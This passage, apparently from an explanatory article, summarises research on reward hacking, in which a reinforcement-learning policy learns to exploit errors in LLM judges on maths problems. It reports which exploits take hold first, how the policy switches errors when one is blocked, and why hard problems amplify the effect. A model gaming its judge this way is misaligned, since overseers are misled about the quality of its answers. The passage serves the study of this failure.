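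They tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 known kinds of bad response. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure was the first to take off. The kind with the highest acceptance rate from the judge was first in only six of them. In six further runs, they recorded a prediction before training, choosing pairs of bad responses for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

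The starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced responses that triggered these errors, and in control runs it never learned to exploit them. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples of such responses first. The experiment shows that exposure predicts which of several known errors a policy will exploit, but a larger model might find kinds that nobody thought to measure. The judges were given the correct answer and were meant only to compare the policy's answer with it, so a reference answer does not by itself make a judge safe.

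When the researchers blocked the error that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run, the policy exploited another error only 10 to 20 steps later than it had exploited the first. In some runs, the policy later switched from the first error it exploited to one with lower exposure but a higher acceptance rate. This switch could not be predicted from the starting exposure.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm rewards each response relative to others for the same problem, so when most honest attempts fail, a bad response that the judge accepts is reinforced more strongly. Zhou also saw the largest inflation where the model was usually wrong, and ranked settings by a similar product, the share of answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted.

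It is harder to predict when hacking will start than which errors will take hold first. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the onset depends on the whole training recipe and cannot be predicted from the starting policy alone, because training may uncover an exploit and quickly amplify it even in a policy that rarely hacks at first. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, errors with higher exposure took hold sooner, but the training settings were nearly the same throughout, so a developer who changed the recipe would need to test the timing again.
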